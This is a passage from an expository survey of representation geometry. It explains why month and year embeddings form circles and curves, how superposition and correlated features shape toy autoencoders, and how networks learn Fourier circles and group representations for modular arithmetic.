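They also ranked the whole vocabulary by seasonality. For each word, they measured its affinity with each month, placed the twelve values as weights around a clock face, and found the balance point. Its direction gives the word's season, and its distance from the centre gives the strength of the seasonal signal. The top 100 words reconstructed the months' scores very closely, and the error fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of words. Random words also helped, but less. The ranking already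 uses the calendar order that the reconstruction recovers, so the chosen words were bound to do well. The experiment with 1,000 dimensions is stronger evidence because it involved no such selection.

### Why the deleted scores come back

A small invented example shows how vectors can restore scores that have been set to zero. The score of any two seasonal words, including months, is the cosine of the angle between their places in the year, with 30 degrees to a month. December and January score 0.87, and December and June score −1. If we add other seasonal words, spread evenly over the year, and keep only the two strongest modes, the months lie on a circle of radius 1. The table shows what happens when the months' scores with one another are set to zero.

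| Other seasonal words | Largest eigenvalue before deletion | Largest eigenvalue after | Radius of the months' circle after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 9.7 | 0.67 |
| 120 | 66 | 65.5 | 0.92 |
| 1,200 | 606 | 605.9 | 0.99 |

December and January both score high with the winter words and low with the summer words. The two strongest modes fit those scores by placing December and January side by side, so two-dimensional vectors cannot also fit the zeros. Fitting the zeros takes two more modes, with negative eigenvalues between −3.7 (for 12 other words) and −5.9 (for 1,200). Four-dimensional vectors would include these modes, and the products of word and context vectors would then reproduce the deletion exactly.

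The circle therefore survives the deletion because the vectors have too few dimensions to represent it. In a real vocabulary, the modes that carry the deletion compete with thousands of others for a place among the strongest 1,000. Karkada and colleagues suggest the same explanation for why their map of the United States matched the geography better when the static embeddings had fewer dimensions.

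### A model of the seasons

Karkada and colleagues derive such scores from a simple model of how the season affects word choice. Each word i has a seasonal centre t_i, the time of year when it is most common. At time t, its probability is

P(i | t) = P(i) × (1 + g(t − t_i))

where g is highest at zero, falls off symmetrically on both sides and averages to zero over the year. The model also assumes that words occur independently of one another once the time of year is fixed. The probability of finding words i and j together at time t is then

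P(i) P(j) × (1 + g(t − t_i)) × (1 + g(t − t_j))

Multiplying out the brackets and averaging over the year removes the two terms that contain a single g, because g averages to zero. What remains is

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) × (1 + K(t_i − t_j))

where K(Δ) is the average over the year of g(u) × g(u + Δ). If g is a cosine wave of height 0.8, for example, a word is 1.8 times as common as usual at its peak and 0.2 times as common half a year later. K is then a cosine wave of height 0.32. Two words that peak together co-occur 1.32 times as often as chance, and two that peak half a year apart co-occur 0.68 times as often.

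Co-occurrence now depends only on the interval between two seasonal centres. Karkada and colleagues assumed this translation symmetry for the months, but here it follows from the model for every seasonal word. If the centres are evenly spaced, the table of PMI values, log(1 + K), is circulant, and its eigenvectors are the Fourier modes of Proposition 1.

An eigenvalue of such a table is a sum with one term for each word, so it grows in proportion to the number of seasonal words. In the cosine wave example, the mode with one cycle per year has an eigenvalue of about 16 for 100 words and 164 for 1,000. Deleting the months' scores changes 144 entries in either case. By Weyl's theorem, no eigenvalue can move by more than the size of the change, which is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the table of differences. By the Davis–Kahan theorem, the eigenvectors turn by an angle of at most roughly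 the size of the change divided by the gap between their eigenvalues and the others. The gaps grow with the number of seasonal words while the size of the change stays the same, so the angle shrinks towards zero.

This guarantee holds in the limit of many words and a fixed number of dimensions, so it doesn't establish how many seasonal words are enough in English. It is also weaker for the faster waves, whose eigenvalues are small and close together, so a deletion should damage the ripples before the circle. Real words also differ in many ways other than season. In an extended model, Karkada and colleagues also give each word yes-or-no attributes such as gender. They prove that these attributes occupy separate modes and leave the seasonal modes intact, provided that attributes and seasons influence co-occurrence independently.

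### From hidden variables to manifolds

This argument also applies outside language. *Discovering latent topology and geometry in data* (Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy, 2022) gives the example of photographs of a car taken every five degrees around a circle. Each photograph has 110,592 pixels, yet the first three principal components arrange the photographs in an irregular loop that follows the camera's position. The paper proves that this happens when many measurements depend, each in its own way, on the same hidden position, provided that the correlations distinguish any two positions and the measurements vary independently once the positions are fixed. The more measurements there are for each item, the more closely the principal components follow a copy of the space of positions. A month's scores with thousands of other words resemble such measurements, although words are not as independent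 as the theorem requires.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley took a similar idea to language models in their 2025 paper on the origins of representation manifolds. They start from the concept, without modelling the text, and define a feature as a *metric space*, a set of values with a distance between any two of them. Hues form a circle with distances measured along the arc, and years form an interval. The categories of a hierarchy are separate points whose distances follow the branches of a tree. A feature that is either present or absent has one point.

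Their first hypothesis, *continuous correspondence*, is that each value of the feature has its own direction in the model's vector space and that the direction changes continuously with the value. If the set of values is closed and bounded, the representation must have the same topology as the feature. A circle of values becomes a closed loop, which may be bent or stretched, and an interval becomes a curve that does not cross itself.

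The second hypothesis concerns distance. *Cosine similarity* is the inner product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1. Modell and colleagues suppose that for values close together it depends only on their distance d:

cosine similarity = g(d²)

This g is unrelated to the seasonal one. It must have continuous second derivatives and a negative slope at zero, so that similarity falls as values move apart. It can otherwise have any shape, and we don't need to know which.

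These assumptions determine lengths along the manifold. The squared straight-line distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. For a small d, this is close to −2g′(0) × d², so the distance itself is close to √(−2g′(0)) × d. Cutting a path into ever smaller steps and adding them up makes the error vanish, which gives their Theorem 1:

length along the manifold = √(−2g′(0)) × length in the feature

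On an ideal circle of months with radius 1, each month covers a distance of π/6, or about 0.52, along the circle. January and July are 3.14 apart along the circle but only 2 apart in a straight line. Straight-line distance therefore places July too close to January, while dividing the distance along the circle by π/6 gives the correct six months.

### Colours, dates and years

Modell and colleagues tested this on the loops of colours and dates in OpenAI's text-embedding model and on the curve of twentieth-century years in GPT-2-small. They first plotted cosine similarity against squared distance in the assumed feature to see whether similarity declined as distance increased from zero. They then estimated distances along the manifold from nearest-neighbour links, like those they had used to check the order of the years, and compared these with distances in the feature.

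For the dates, the two distances correlated at 0.97. Cosine similarity did not fit the calendar at long distances. The second hypothesis allows this because it covers only nearby values. For the colours, Modell and colleagues call a match with the colour wheel "weakly plausible".

The years are in almost perfect order along the curve, but they didn't fit at first because the later ones are further apart. When Modell and colleagues replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, the correlation rose to 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

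Modell and colleagues chose the logarithm after the plain scale had failed. Some scale was always going to fit, because Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy (2021) had shown in *Matrix factorisation and the interpretation of geodesic distance* that, for a single hidden variable and a smooth kernel, distance along the manifold always matches distance in the variable after some stretching of its scale. The correlation of 0.99 is therefore informative only because a simple formula achieves it, with a constant taken from the model's release date. Modell and colleagues also note that their neighbour graphs can contain short cuts across a bend and often need pruning by hand. In the text embeddings, they got a match only by keeping just the first few principal components, although the others also contained clear structure.

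*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) raises the more basic objection that the coordinates of a representation space are partly arbitrary. Stretching one axis and adjusting the weights that read from it changes the cosine similarities but not the network's outputs. A loop is still a loop after the stretching, so the objection doesn't affect the first hypothesis, but distances along the loop change. The objection is more serious for GPT-2's internal vectors than for the text embeddings, which people normally compare by cosine similarity.

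### How the two accounts fit together

The 2021 paper by Whiteley and colleagues connects the two accounts. They factorized tables whose entries depend on hidden positions and proved that the resulting points lie near a manifold. If the kernel is smooth and translation-symmetric, distances along the manifold match the distances between the hidden positions, apart from a linear rescaling. In one test, their data recorded only which pairs of about 10,000 airports had flights between them. The ten-dimensional embedding warped the United States, but measuring along the surface put New York and Los Angeles at opposite ends of the country. The table of seasonal words has the same form, so with a smooth kernel, the model of Karkada and colleagues implies both hypotheses of Modell and colleagues and explains them by the statistics of the text.

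The exponential kernel, which fits the months and years in Wikipedia, is not smooth because it has a sharp peak at zero. Under this kernel, the distance between nearby vectors grows as the square root of d. Cutting a path into four times as many steps only halves the length of each step, so the total length doubles, and it grows without limit as the cuts get finer. The manifold would have no finite length, and Theorem 1 would not apply.

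This hardly matters for real words, because there are only twelve months and vectors that keep only a few Fourier modes lie on a smooth curve. But it limits what the test on dates can show. Translation symmetry makes all one-day steps equally long, so distance along the neighbour graph grows in proportion to the number of days whether or not the kernel is smooth. Only the cosine similarities of dates very close together could distinguish the two kernels.

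The accounts lead to different expectations about how years are spaced. If co-occurrence depends only on the interval between two years, 1900 and 1901 should be as far apart as 1998 and 1999. Karkada and colleagues found roughly this pattern in Wikipedia, with kinks at the world wars, and a similar curve in Gemma 2 2B. Modell and colleagues found uneven spacing in GPT-2-small. These results may not conflict, because the models and training texts differ and Modell and colleagues used vectors reconstructed by a sparse autoencoder. But the GPT-2 result is evidence against an evenly spaced latent coordinate, at least in that model. Modell and colleagues can account for the uneven spacing by changing the metric. Karkada and colleagues could do so by moving the years along their latent coordinate, but would then lose the exact formula for the curve.

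The theory of Modell and colleagues is also hard to refute because the metric can be chosen freely. A jump in the vectors where the concept changes gradually would contradict the first hypothesis. Gupta and colleagues found something like this when they added clock times to the weekdays and the vectors stayed in seven separate clusters. But the weekday can also be treated as a feature with seven separate values. The theory then allows the ring but doesn't predict its distances, because no continuous path connects the values. To test the theory, a researcher has to fix the metric beforehand, and the obvious choice can be wrong. Whiteley and colleagues factorized the correlations between daily temperatures in 2,211 cities and recovered the latitudes but not the longitudes. Those correlations hardly depend on longitude, perhaps because averaging over a day removes the effect of the Earth's rotation.

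The seasonal account makes a riskier prediction because it specifies which words should matter. It would have failed if the number words had restored the circle as well as the seasonal words did. Karkada and colleagues did not report the reverse experiment, which would keep the months' scores with one another and delete their scores with the seasonal words. If the circle stayed just as clear at 1,000 dimensions, it would not depend on the rest of the vocabulary, and the seasonal words would be a backup. Some rings do form without such help. Noroozizadeh and colleagues obtained them from arbitrary tokens, using only the links of the ring as data.

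## Correlated and mutually exclusive features squeezed into few dimensions

The months still formed a circle after their co-occurrences were deleted because the vectors had too few dimensions to represent the deletion. Language models are also short of dimensions, since text has far more properties than a residual stream has entries. *Superposition* means storing more features than there are dimensions, along directions that are not all at right angles. The theory of superposition developed separately from the theory of word vectors, and it gives another reason why features might form rings.

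### Two features in one dimension

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small *autoencoders*, networks that squeeze their input through a narrow middle layer and then try to restore it. The input x is a list of n features. Each one is 0 with a fixed probability, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list to m numbers, with m smaller than n, and the same matrix expands it again:

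h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The function ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0, and b holds a constant, the *bias*, for each feature. Each feature i has its own column w_i of W, which is its vector in the middle layer. Before the bias and the ReLU, the restored value of feature i is

(w_i · w_i) x_i + the sum over all other features j of (w_i · w_j) x_j

The second part is *interference* from the other features. Training minimises the squared differences between x and x′, each weighted by the feature's importance.

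Without the ReLU, the best such network keeps the m most important features at right angles to one another and drops the rest. The ReLU lets features share a dimension because it removes negative interference on a feature that should be 0. Suppose two features share a single dimension, one at +1 and the other at −1. If only the first is active, with value 0.8, the middle layer holds 0.8, and the network correctly restores 0.8 for the first feature and ReLU(−0.8) = 0 for the second. The arrangement fails only when both features are active, which happens for one input in 400 if each is independently active 5% of the time. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the share of variance this network fails to restore shrinks towards zero as the features get rarer, while any decoder without a nonlinearity leaves at least half the variance unexplained.

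Elhage and colleagues call such a pair *antipodal*. With five features in two dimensions, their network kept only the two most important features when all five were usually active. When each feature was 0 for 80% of inputs, the network stored four as two antipodal pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Larger networks, with 400 features in 30 dimensions, arranged their features in pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons that lay at right angles to one another. The team thought some of this looked "too elegant to be true" and was probably peculiar to the toy model. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah added that the clean shapes depend on how many features compete for each dimension and on how long training lasts.

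### What mutual exclusivity alone does

A date contains only one month, so the twelve months are mutually exclusive. That may not be enough to explain the ring, and we can work out exactly what geometry exclusivity alone produces.

Take n features that are either on (1) or off (0), with only one on at a time. Place their vectors at the corners of a regular polygon in two dimensions, with squared length

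a = 1 / (1 − cos(360°/n))

and give every feature the bias −a cos(360°/n). For twelve features, a is 7.46 and the bias is −6.46. This is what the network computes when January is on:

| Feature | Inner product with January | After adding the bias | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 7.46 | 1 | 1 |
| Its two neighbours | 6.46 | 0 | 0 |
| Two steps away | 3.73 | −2.73 | 0 |
| Three steps away | 0 | −6.46 | 0 |
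| Opposite | −7.46 | −13.93 | 0 |

The features four and five steps away also come out negative, so the network restores all twelve values exactly. The same construction works in two dimensions for any larger number of features, but the vectors must be longer. A hundred features need a squared length of about 507. The features must also be strictly on or off, as words in a passage are. With twelve features, a value of 0.9 would come back as 0.25.

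The calculation does not depend on which feature sits at which corner. Twelve features can go round a ring in 19,958,400 orders, not counting rotations and mirror images, and all of them restore the input equally well. The spacing can also vary, because if two corners move closer together, lengthening all the vectors makes the restoration exact again. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) describes a similar freedom in the toy model with six features in two dimensions, where irregular versions of known polygon solutions have the same loss as the regular ones.

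A shortage of dimensions also does not by itself favour a ring. For n features represented by vectors of length 1 in m dimensions, Shi and colleagues give a lower limit of n(n − m)/m on the total squared interference between different features, which is 60 for twelve features in two dimensions. Twelve evenly spaced vectors reach that limit, but so do two groups of six identical vectors, with the groups at right angles to each other.

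Exclusivity can therefore explain why the months form a ring, but not why December sits next to January. It also describes text poorly, because a passage often mentions several months. If January and February were both on, the network above would output 7.46 for each instead of 1, and 3.73 for March and December, which are both off. The obvious candidate for explaining the calendar order is that some months tend to occur together.

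### Features that occur together

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on features that were not independent. In a *correlated set*, all the features were on or off together, but each took its own random value when on. In an *anticorrelated set*, at most one feature could be on at a time.

The network placed the members of each pair at right angles when it had two correlated pairs of features in two dimensions, and opposite each other when the two pairs were anticorrelated. With three correlated pairs in two dimensions, it could not place every pair at right angles, and the six features formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. If the members of a pair must interfere, it is better for them to increase each other's values than to cancel out. As the features became active more often, the pairs merged one by one, each into a single direction for the sum of its two members,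 which is what principal component analysis would have kept.

Applied to the calendar, these rules correctly suggest that months that occur together lie side by side and months that seldom do lie on opposite sides, but Elhage and colleagues did not train on a ring of correlations. Their first rule also implies that twelve related months would not form a ring if there were enough dimensions. Given ten dimensions and 20 features in two correlated sets of ten, the network put the members of each set almost at right angles to one another.

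In the same Anthropic update, Olah and Josh Batson spaced many features evenly around a circle, picked a random angle for each input, and switched on the features near that angle, most strongly those closest to it. They reported an "emergent discretization", in which the network represented the continuous circle by discrete units. They called the results extremely preliminary and suspected that, at the smallest scale, the effect was a failure of the optimiser. Elsewhere in the update, Olah remarked that interference between features "always seems harmful". That was the usual view at the time, but it makes the calendar order of months hard to explain, because a network that only avoided interference would keep related months apart.

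### Interference that helps

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that interference between correlated features can be useful. If "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear in the same passages, "December" is evidence for "Christmas", so some overlap between their vectors helps the network reconstruct both.

The clearest case is a network without a ReLU. A classical result says that its best WᵀW is the *projector* onto the m leading principal components of the data. This is a matrix that keeps the part of the input lying in those m directions and removes the rest. For twelve months on a ring with m = 2, the inner product of two month vectors in this solution is

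(1/6) × cos(30° × the number of months between them)

Suppose only the time of year varies, and each month's value, measured from its average, is the cosine of its distance from the present. In December, the value is 1 for December, 0.87 for November and January, and −1 for June. To reconstruct December's value, the network adds twelve terms, each a month's value times its inner product with December. December contributes 0.17, November and January together contribute 0.25, and June contributes 0.17 because its value and inner product are both negative. The twelve terms sum to exactly 1. Five-sixths of that total is interference from the other eleven months, so the reconstruction would be wrong without it.

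Such a solution also needs much smaller weights. The squared lengths of the vectors in a projector add up to m. A network that stores each feature separately and filters the interference with a ReLU needs vectors of length about 1, so their squared lengths add up to d, the number of features it represents. For the ring, these totals are 2 and 12. The total for the exclusive-months polygon is much larger, at 12 × 7.46, or about 90. Most language models are trained with *weight decay*, which pulls all weights towards zero. This favours the solution with smaller weights wherever it restores the data well enough.

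Linear projection onto m directions preserves the data only if they nearly fit into m dimensions. Two numbers can represent the time of year, but they cannot represent that a passage mentions March and May without April. Projection discards whatever lies outside the m directions, which can cause a false positive for an absent word. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove many of these errors, so one network can combine projection with ReLU filtering.

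### The ring of twelve

Prieto and colleagues tested this on artificial data with twelve on-or-off features. For each input, they sampled a position on a circle, and features closer to that position were more likely to be on. They trained autoencoders with different numbers of dimensions, with and without the ReLU.

Without the ReLU, the network learned the projector, as the theory requires. With the ReLU, the result depended on the number of dimensions. Below six, the network learned nearly the same circle. From six to ten, it instead stored the features as antipodal pairs, placing features that were rarely active together at opposite ends of a line. The change at six makes sense because six dimensions are just enough to give each of six pairs its own line. With twelve dimensions, every feature had its own direction and the features no longer formed a circle.

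When the experiment was repeated with features arranged on a figure of eight and on a sphere, the networks with and without the ReLU gave matching results in two and three dimensions but different results in more dimensions.

### Ten thousand words

Prieto and colleagues took their real data from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They chose the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding function words such as "the", and recorded which of them appeared in each stretch of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. This gave about 1.6 million training examples. They then trained the same kind of autoencoder, with a ReLU and 1,000 dimensions, to reconstruct the list of words. In this set-up, which they call Bag-of-Words Superposition, the correlations come from real text and the experimenter knows exactly which features are in the input.

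The vectors for the twelve months formed a circle in their first two principal components. The months' columns in the raw data also formed a circle, before any network was involved. To check that recovering the months did not require the ReLU, the team fitted a decoder without one. It recovered them with an R² of 0.98, although no two month vectors were at right angles.

The figure of 0.98 also implies that the twelve vectors extend well beyond the plane of the circle, because two dimensions could record the season but not the individual months. The circle is the leading pattern in a larger arrangement. In three dimensions, Prieto and colleagues saw the circle undulate, like the rings in language models.

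Seasonal words pointed in roughly the same direction as their months, as "Christmas" did with "December". When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, the network restored it as 0.2 instead of 1, but in 81% of the test passages that contained it, the surrounding words brought the value closer to 1. When all twelve months were present, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancelled, so a list of months did not make the network wrongly output "Christmas". "Beatles" depended even more on context. The network could hardly restore it when it appeared alone, but in real passages the R² for "Beatles" was above 0.5.

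The structure weakened with more dimensions. With 200 dimensions, a two-dimensional map of all the word vectors showed distinct clusters of verbs, personal names and sports. With 800, the clusters were much less distinct, but adding weight decay restored them. This comparison covered the whole vocabulary, so it is only indirect evidence about the ring of months. The months lost their structure at fewer dimensions than the Roman numerals I to X, which are rarer. Frequent words contribute more to the loss, so they get their own directions first.

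Words can form a meaningful shape even when the network stores them poorly. When Prieto and colleagues mapped only the words that the network reconstructed badly, with an R² below 0.3, the words still formed sensible clusters. The network had placed them near words they often appear with, though it did not yet have enough room to represent them distinctly.

### Where this meets the eigenvectors, and where it doesn't

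For the network without a ReLU, the compression view and the eigenvector account of word vectors are nearly the same theory, since both keep the leading modes of a table of associations. For on-or-off words, the covariance of two words is the probability that both appear minus the product of their separate probabilities. The co-occurrence matrix M* has a numerator of the same form, but its probabilities come from counting pairs of nearby words instead of passages. If the covariance of two months depends only on the interval between them, the argument Karkada and colleagues give for M* applies unchanged, and the modes are sine and cosine waves.

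Word2vec and the autoencoder differ in ways that affect the shape. M* divides by the words' frequencies and the covariance does not, so an autoencoder uses its dimensions for common words first. Word2vec also scales each mode by the square root of its eigenvalue, which makes the faster waves smaller, whereas a projector weights every mode it keeps equally. With a projector, an isolated ring of months squeezed into four dimensions would therefore have a first and a second circle of the same size, and a plot of two principal components might not show the familiar ring.

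The accounts disagree most about what happens when there are plenty of dimensions. An autoencoder has to reconstruct each word separately, so with enough dimensions its vectors move to right angles and the ring vanishes. Word2vec has to reproduce M*, which contains the ring, so extra dimensions only add finer ripples. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found a flat ring that formed with dimensions to spare. This is evidence that the ring is part of what the model has to learn, rather than a result of having too few dimensions, at least for the kind of loss they used. Training language models of different widths on the same text would be a more direct test.

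A language model's task is more like word2vec's than an autoencoder's, because the model predicts words it has not yet seen. Prieto and colleagues found the ring of months in a small transformer, but they had trained it to report which words had already appeared, so it too was reconstructing its input. They also say they have no complete theory of when a network relies on helpful interference and when it relies on filtering.

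Engels and colleagues took the rings of days and months in language models as evidence that some features need more than one dimension. The results of Prieto and colleagues weaken that inference. Their autoencoder received twelve separate on-or-off features, one for each month, and compression alone arranged them in a ring. A ring in a plot is therefore compatible with a model that has only one-dimensional features. This explanation does not cover networks that learn wrap-around addition from examples in which every pair of numbers occurs equally often, and Prieto and colleagues accept that the circles in those networks must have another source.

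## Shapes that a task requires

Addition *modulo* 7 is addition on a clock face with seven hours, numbered 0 to 6. Five plus four is 9, which wraps round to 2. The complete table has 49 sums. Each pair of inputs occurs once, and each input occurs once with each answer, so any two numbers appear together equally often. If we wrote the table out as text, every entry of its co-occurrence matrix M* would be zero, so co-occurrence could not explain a ring. Small networks that learn such tables nevertheless arrange the numbers in circles. These networks are the best evidence that a model can build a curved shape because a computation needs it.

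### Adding numbers by adding angles

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The networks soon got the training sums right but failed on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the data, when they began to answer almost all of them correctly. Researchers call this delayed success *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how the networks add.

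Each number a becomes an angle A = 2πka/p, where p is the modulus and k is a whole number, the wavenumber. The embedding stores the cosine and sine of this angle, which is a position on a circle. The attention and neuron layers then combine the two inputs through the identities

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B
sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

To score a candidate answer c with angle C, the output layer computes

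cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The score is 1 when c is the right answer and lower otherwise. The output layer can compute this score with fixed weights, because cos C and sin C are constants for each candidate.

For example, with k = 1, the numbers modulo 7 are spaced 51.4 degrees apart on the circle. The number 5 is at (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 is at (−0.90, −0.43). Adding them with the angle-addition identities gives (−0.22, 0.97), which is the position of 2.

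The next table gives the scores of the candidates according to how many steps they are from the right answer.

| Wavenumber | Right answer | 1 step away | 2 steps away | 3 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
| k = 3 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 |
| Sum | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A single wave separates the right answer from the nearest wrong one by only 0.38. The sum of the three separates it from every wrong answer by at least 3.5. Making one wave three times as strong would give a gap of 1.13, so most of the gain comes from the three waves giving different scores to the wrong answers.

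With a modulus of 113, a single wave scores the right answer only about 0.0015 above the closest wrong one, so a network needs several circles. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used wavenumbers k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With k = 14, a candidate 8 steps from the right answer scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 is one short of 113. The neighbours of 0 on that circle are therefore 8 and 105, not 1 and 112. With k = 35, the candidate 8 steps away scores −0.99. Four other training runs used three or four circles, with different sets of wavenumbers.

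The network depends on these circles. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in its scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions for these waves from the neurons' output, the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random. Keeping only those ten directions halved the original loss.

Later work found the same method in other settings. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) reports such waves in a one-layer transformer that adds four numbers modulo 31. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports them in an image generator that receives pictures of two numbers and must draw their sum.

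### A network with weights one can write down

In *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023), a network without attention solves the same task, and its weights have an exact formula. Each neuron adds a cosine of A to a cosine of B and squares the result. The square contains twice the product of the two cosines, and

2 cos A cos B = cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

so the wave that the network needs appears, along with others that it doesn't. Gromov gives each cosine a shift, called a *phase*, and requires the phases of the two inputs to add up to the phase of the output. The useful waves from different neurons then line up. If the phases are otherwise random, the other waves cancel, more completely the more neurons there are.

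Gromov found that even plain gradient descent, with no penalty on large weights, arrives at nearly the same weights, with phases that roughly meet this condition. Nanda and colleagues' transformers did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularization. The two studies used different networks and loss functions, so penalizing large weights helps but is not always necessary.

### Why a circle and not a lookup table

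A network can get every sum right without circles. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) constructs a quadratic network like Gromov's that fits the whole table with weights that mix many waves. The transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained first memorized their training sums. The circles formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, while the transformers still did poorly on unseen sums. Weight decay then removed the memorized part, because the circles solve the task with smaller weights.

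Morwani and colleagues proved a theorem based on this preference for small weights. A network's *margin* is the smallest gap, over all examples, between the score of the right answer and that of the highest-scoring wrong answer, with the total size of the weights held fixed. An earlier theorem shows that, as the penalty on the weights shrinks towards zero, the margin of the network with the lowest penalized loss approaches the largest possible value. We can therefore learn what ideal training produces by finding the networks with the largest margin.

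The argument starts with the gap averaged over all wrong answers. A neuron has three lists of weights, one for each of the two inputs and one for the output. Its contribution to the average gap is a sum over waves, and each wave adds the product of its amplitudes in the three lists. If a neuron splits its weights equally between two waves, each amplitude falls by a factor of √2 and each product by a factor of 2.83. The two products together are only 71% of what one wave would give, so each neuron should use a single wave.

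This average is the same for every wave, but the margin depends on the worst case. In the example with modulus 7, a single wave of height 1 puts the right answer 1.17 above the wrong answers on average, but only 0.38 above the nearest one. Three waves of height 1/3 together put it 1.17 above every wrong answer. The best network therefore uses all the waves, each on its own neurons. The theorem holds for any prime modulus p greater than 2, provided the network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons.

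The proof assumes that the neurons square their input, that the training data is the whole table, and that the network's size is measured by adding up the cubes of the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors. When Morwani and colleagues trained such networks, the margin approached the predicted maximum and each neuron had one wave. Networks with ReLU neurons and ordinary weight decay came close, with about 90% of a typical neuron's weight energy in one wave. But the theorem doesn't explain why Nanda and colleagues' main transformer used only five of the 56 available waves.

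### Other operations, other shapes

Modular addition is one example of combining the moves of a group. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) describes a method that a network can use for any finite group. The network looks up the matrices for two moves a and b in one of the group's irreducible representations and multiplies them. To score a candidate answer c, it multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes c and takes the *trace*, the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace is largest when the combined move does nothing, which happens exactly when c is the right answer.

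For the triangle's 2 × 2 irrep, the trace is 2 for doing nothing, −1 for the other two rotations and 0 for the reflections, so the right answer scores at least 2 higher than any other. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is the score in the networks of Nanda and colleagues, apart from a constant. These irreps come from the operation the network has to learn, whereas in the embeddings of chords and stars they come from the symmetry of a corpus. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* also makes this distinction.

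Chughtai and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer to combine pairs of the 120 reorderings of five objects. The network used two of the six nontrivial irreducible representations (irreps). The 1 × 1 "sign" irrep distinguishes reorderings made with an even number of swaps from those made with an odd number. The 4 × 4 "standard" irrep has a trace equal to the number of objects left in place, minus one. Together the two irreps have 1 + 16 = 17 matrix entries, and the network's embeddings used 17 of a possible 120 dimensions. The traces of the two irreps accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores.

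The standard irrep alone is enough to identify the right answer. Its trace is 4 for the right answer and 2 for an answer that is wrong by one swap. Adding the sign irrep at equal strength widens the smallest gap from 2 to 3, much as extra waves widen the gap in addition. But other training runs produced different irreps, in different numbers and in a different order. The operation limits which shapes can appear without determining which ones a given network uses.

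### Which shape comes first

Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, studied how the irreps appear during training. Their networks receive a sequence of k group elements and have to output the result of combining them all in order. Each element enters as a list of numbers, and the lists for different elements are rearrangements of one fixed list, the *encoding*. Marchetti and colleagues prove that neurons that start with tiny weights each line up with a single irrep. Among the irreps not yet learned, they choose the one with the highest value of

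(strength of the irrep in the encoding)^(k + 1) ÷ (Cn)^((k − 1)/2)

Here n is the number of rows in the irrep's matrices, and C is 1 if the irrep is equivalent to its complex conjugate and 2 if not.

Irreps with small matrices therefore have an advantage that grows with the length of the sequence. Suppose the encoding gives every irrep a strength of 1, as it does when each element has its own slot in the list. In the group of reorderings of five objects, the sign irrep then has a value of 1, while the standard irrep has a value of 1/2 when the network combines two elements and 1/16 when it combines five. In the main run of Chughtai and colleagues, the sign irrep appeared first, after about 250 passes, compared with about 50,000 for the standard irrep. Marchetti and colleagues think the effect is too small to show reliably when the network combines only two elements, which would explain why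 other runs differed.

For addition modulo an odd number with a one-hot encoding, every wave has the same value, so the theory doesn't predict which waves the network learns first. This fits the results of Nanda and colleagues, whose networks used different wavenumbers in different training runs. If the encoding favours some waves, the network learns the strongest first.

The result about alignment assumes extremely small starting weights, a squared-error loss over every possible sequence, and neurons that compute a polynomial of degree k. A second theorem shows that if enough neurons align with one irrep, they then compute exactly that irrep's part of the answer. This theorem assumes that a group of neurons becomes active together and stays aligned. Marchetti and colleagues observed this in experiments but did not prove it.

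The number of neurons needed grows exponentially with sequence length. By Marchetti and colleagues' formula, adding two numbers modulo 7 takes 18 neurons and adding ten takes 16,896. Deeper networks can avoid this by combining elements one after another or in pairs. Marchetti and colleagues constructed weights for such networks but did not prove that training finds them. Their experiment with recurrent networks gave partial evidence that it can.

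### A task that flattens a circle

A task can also remove a circle. Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025), in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, gave small networks two angles, each as a point on its own circle. The network had to report whether exactly one of the angles was in the first half of its circle. If the halves meet at 0 and 180 degrees, the answer depends only on the signs of the two sines. Training reduced the weights on the cosines almost to zero, which flattens each circle almost to a line.

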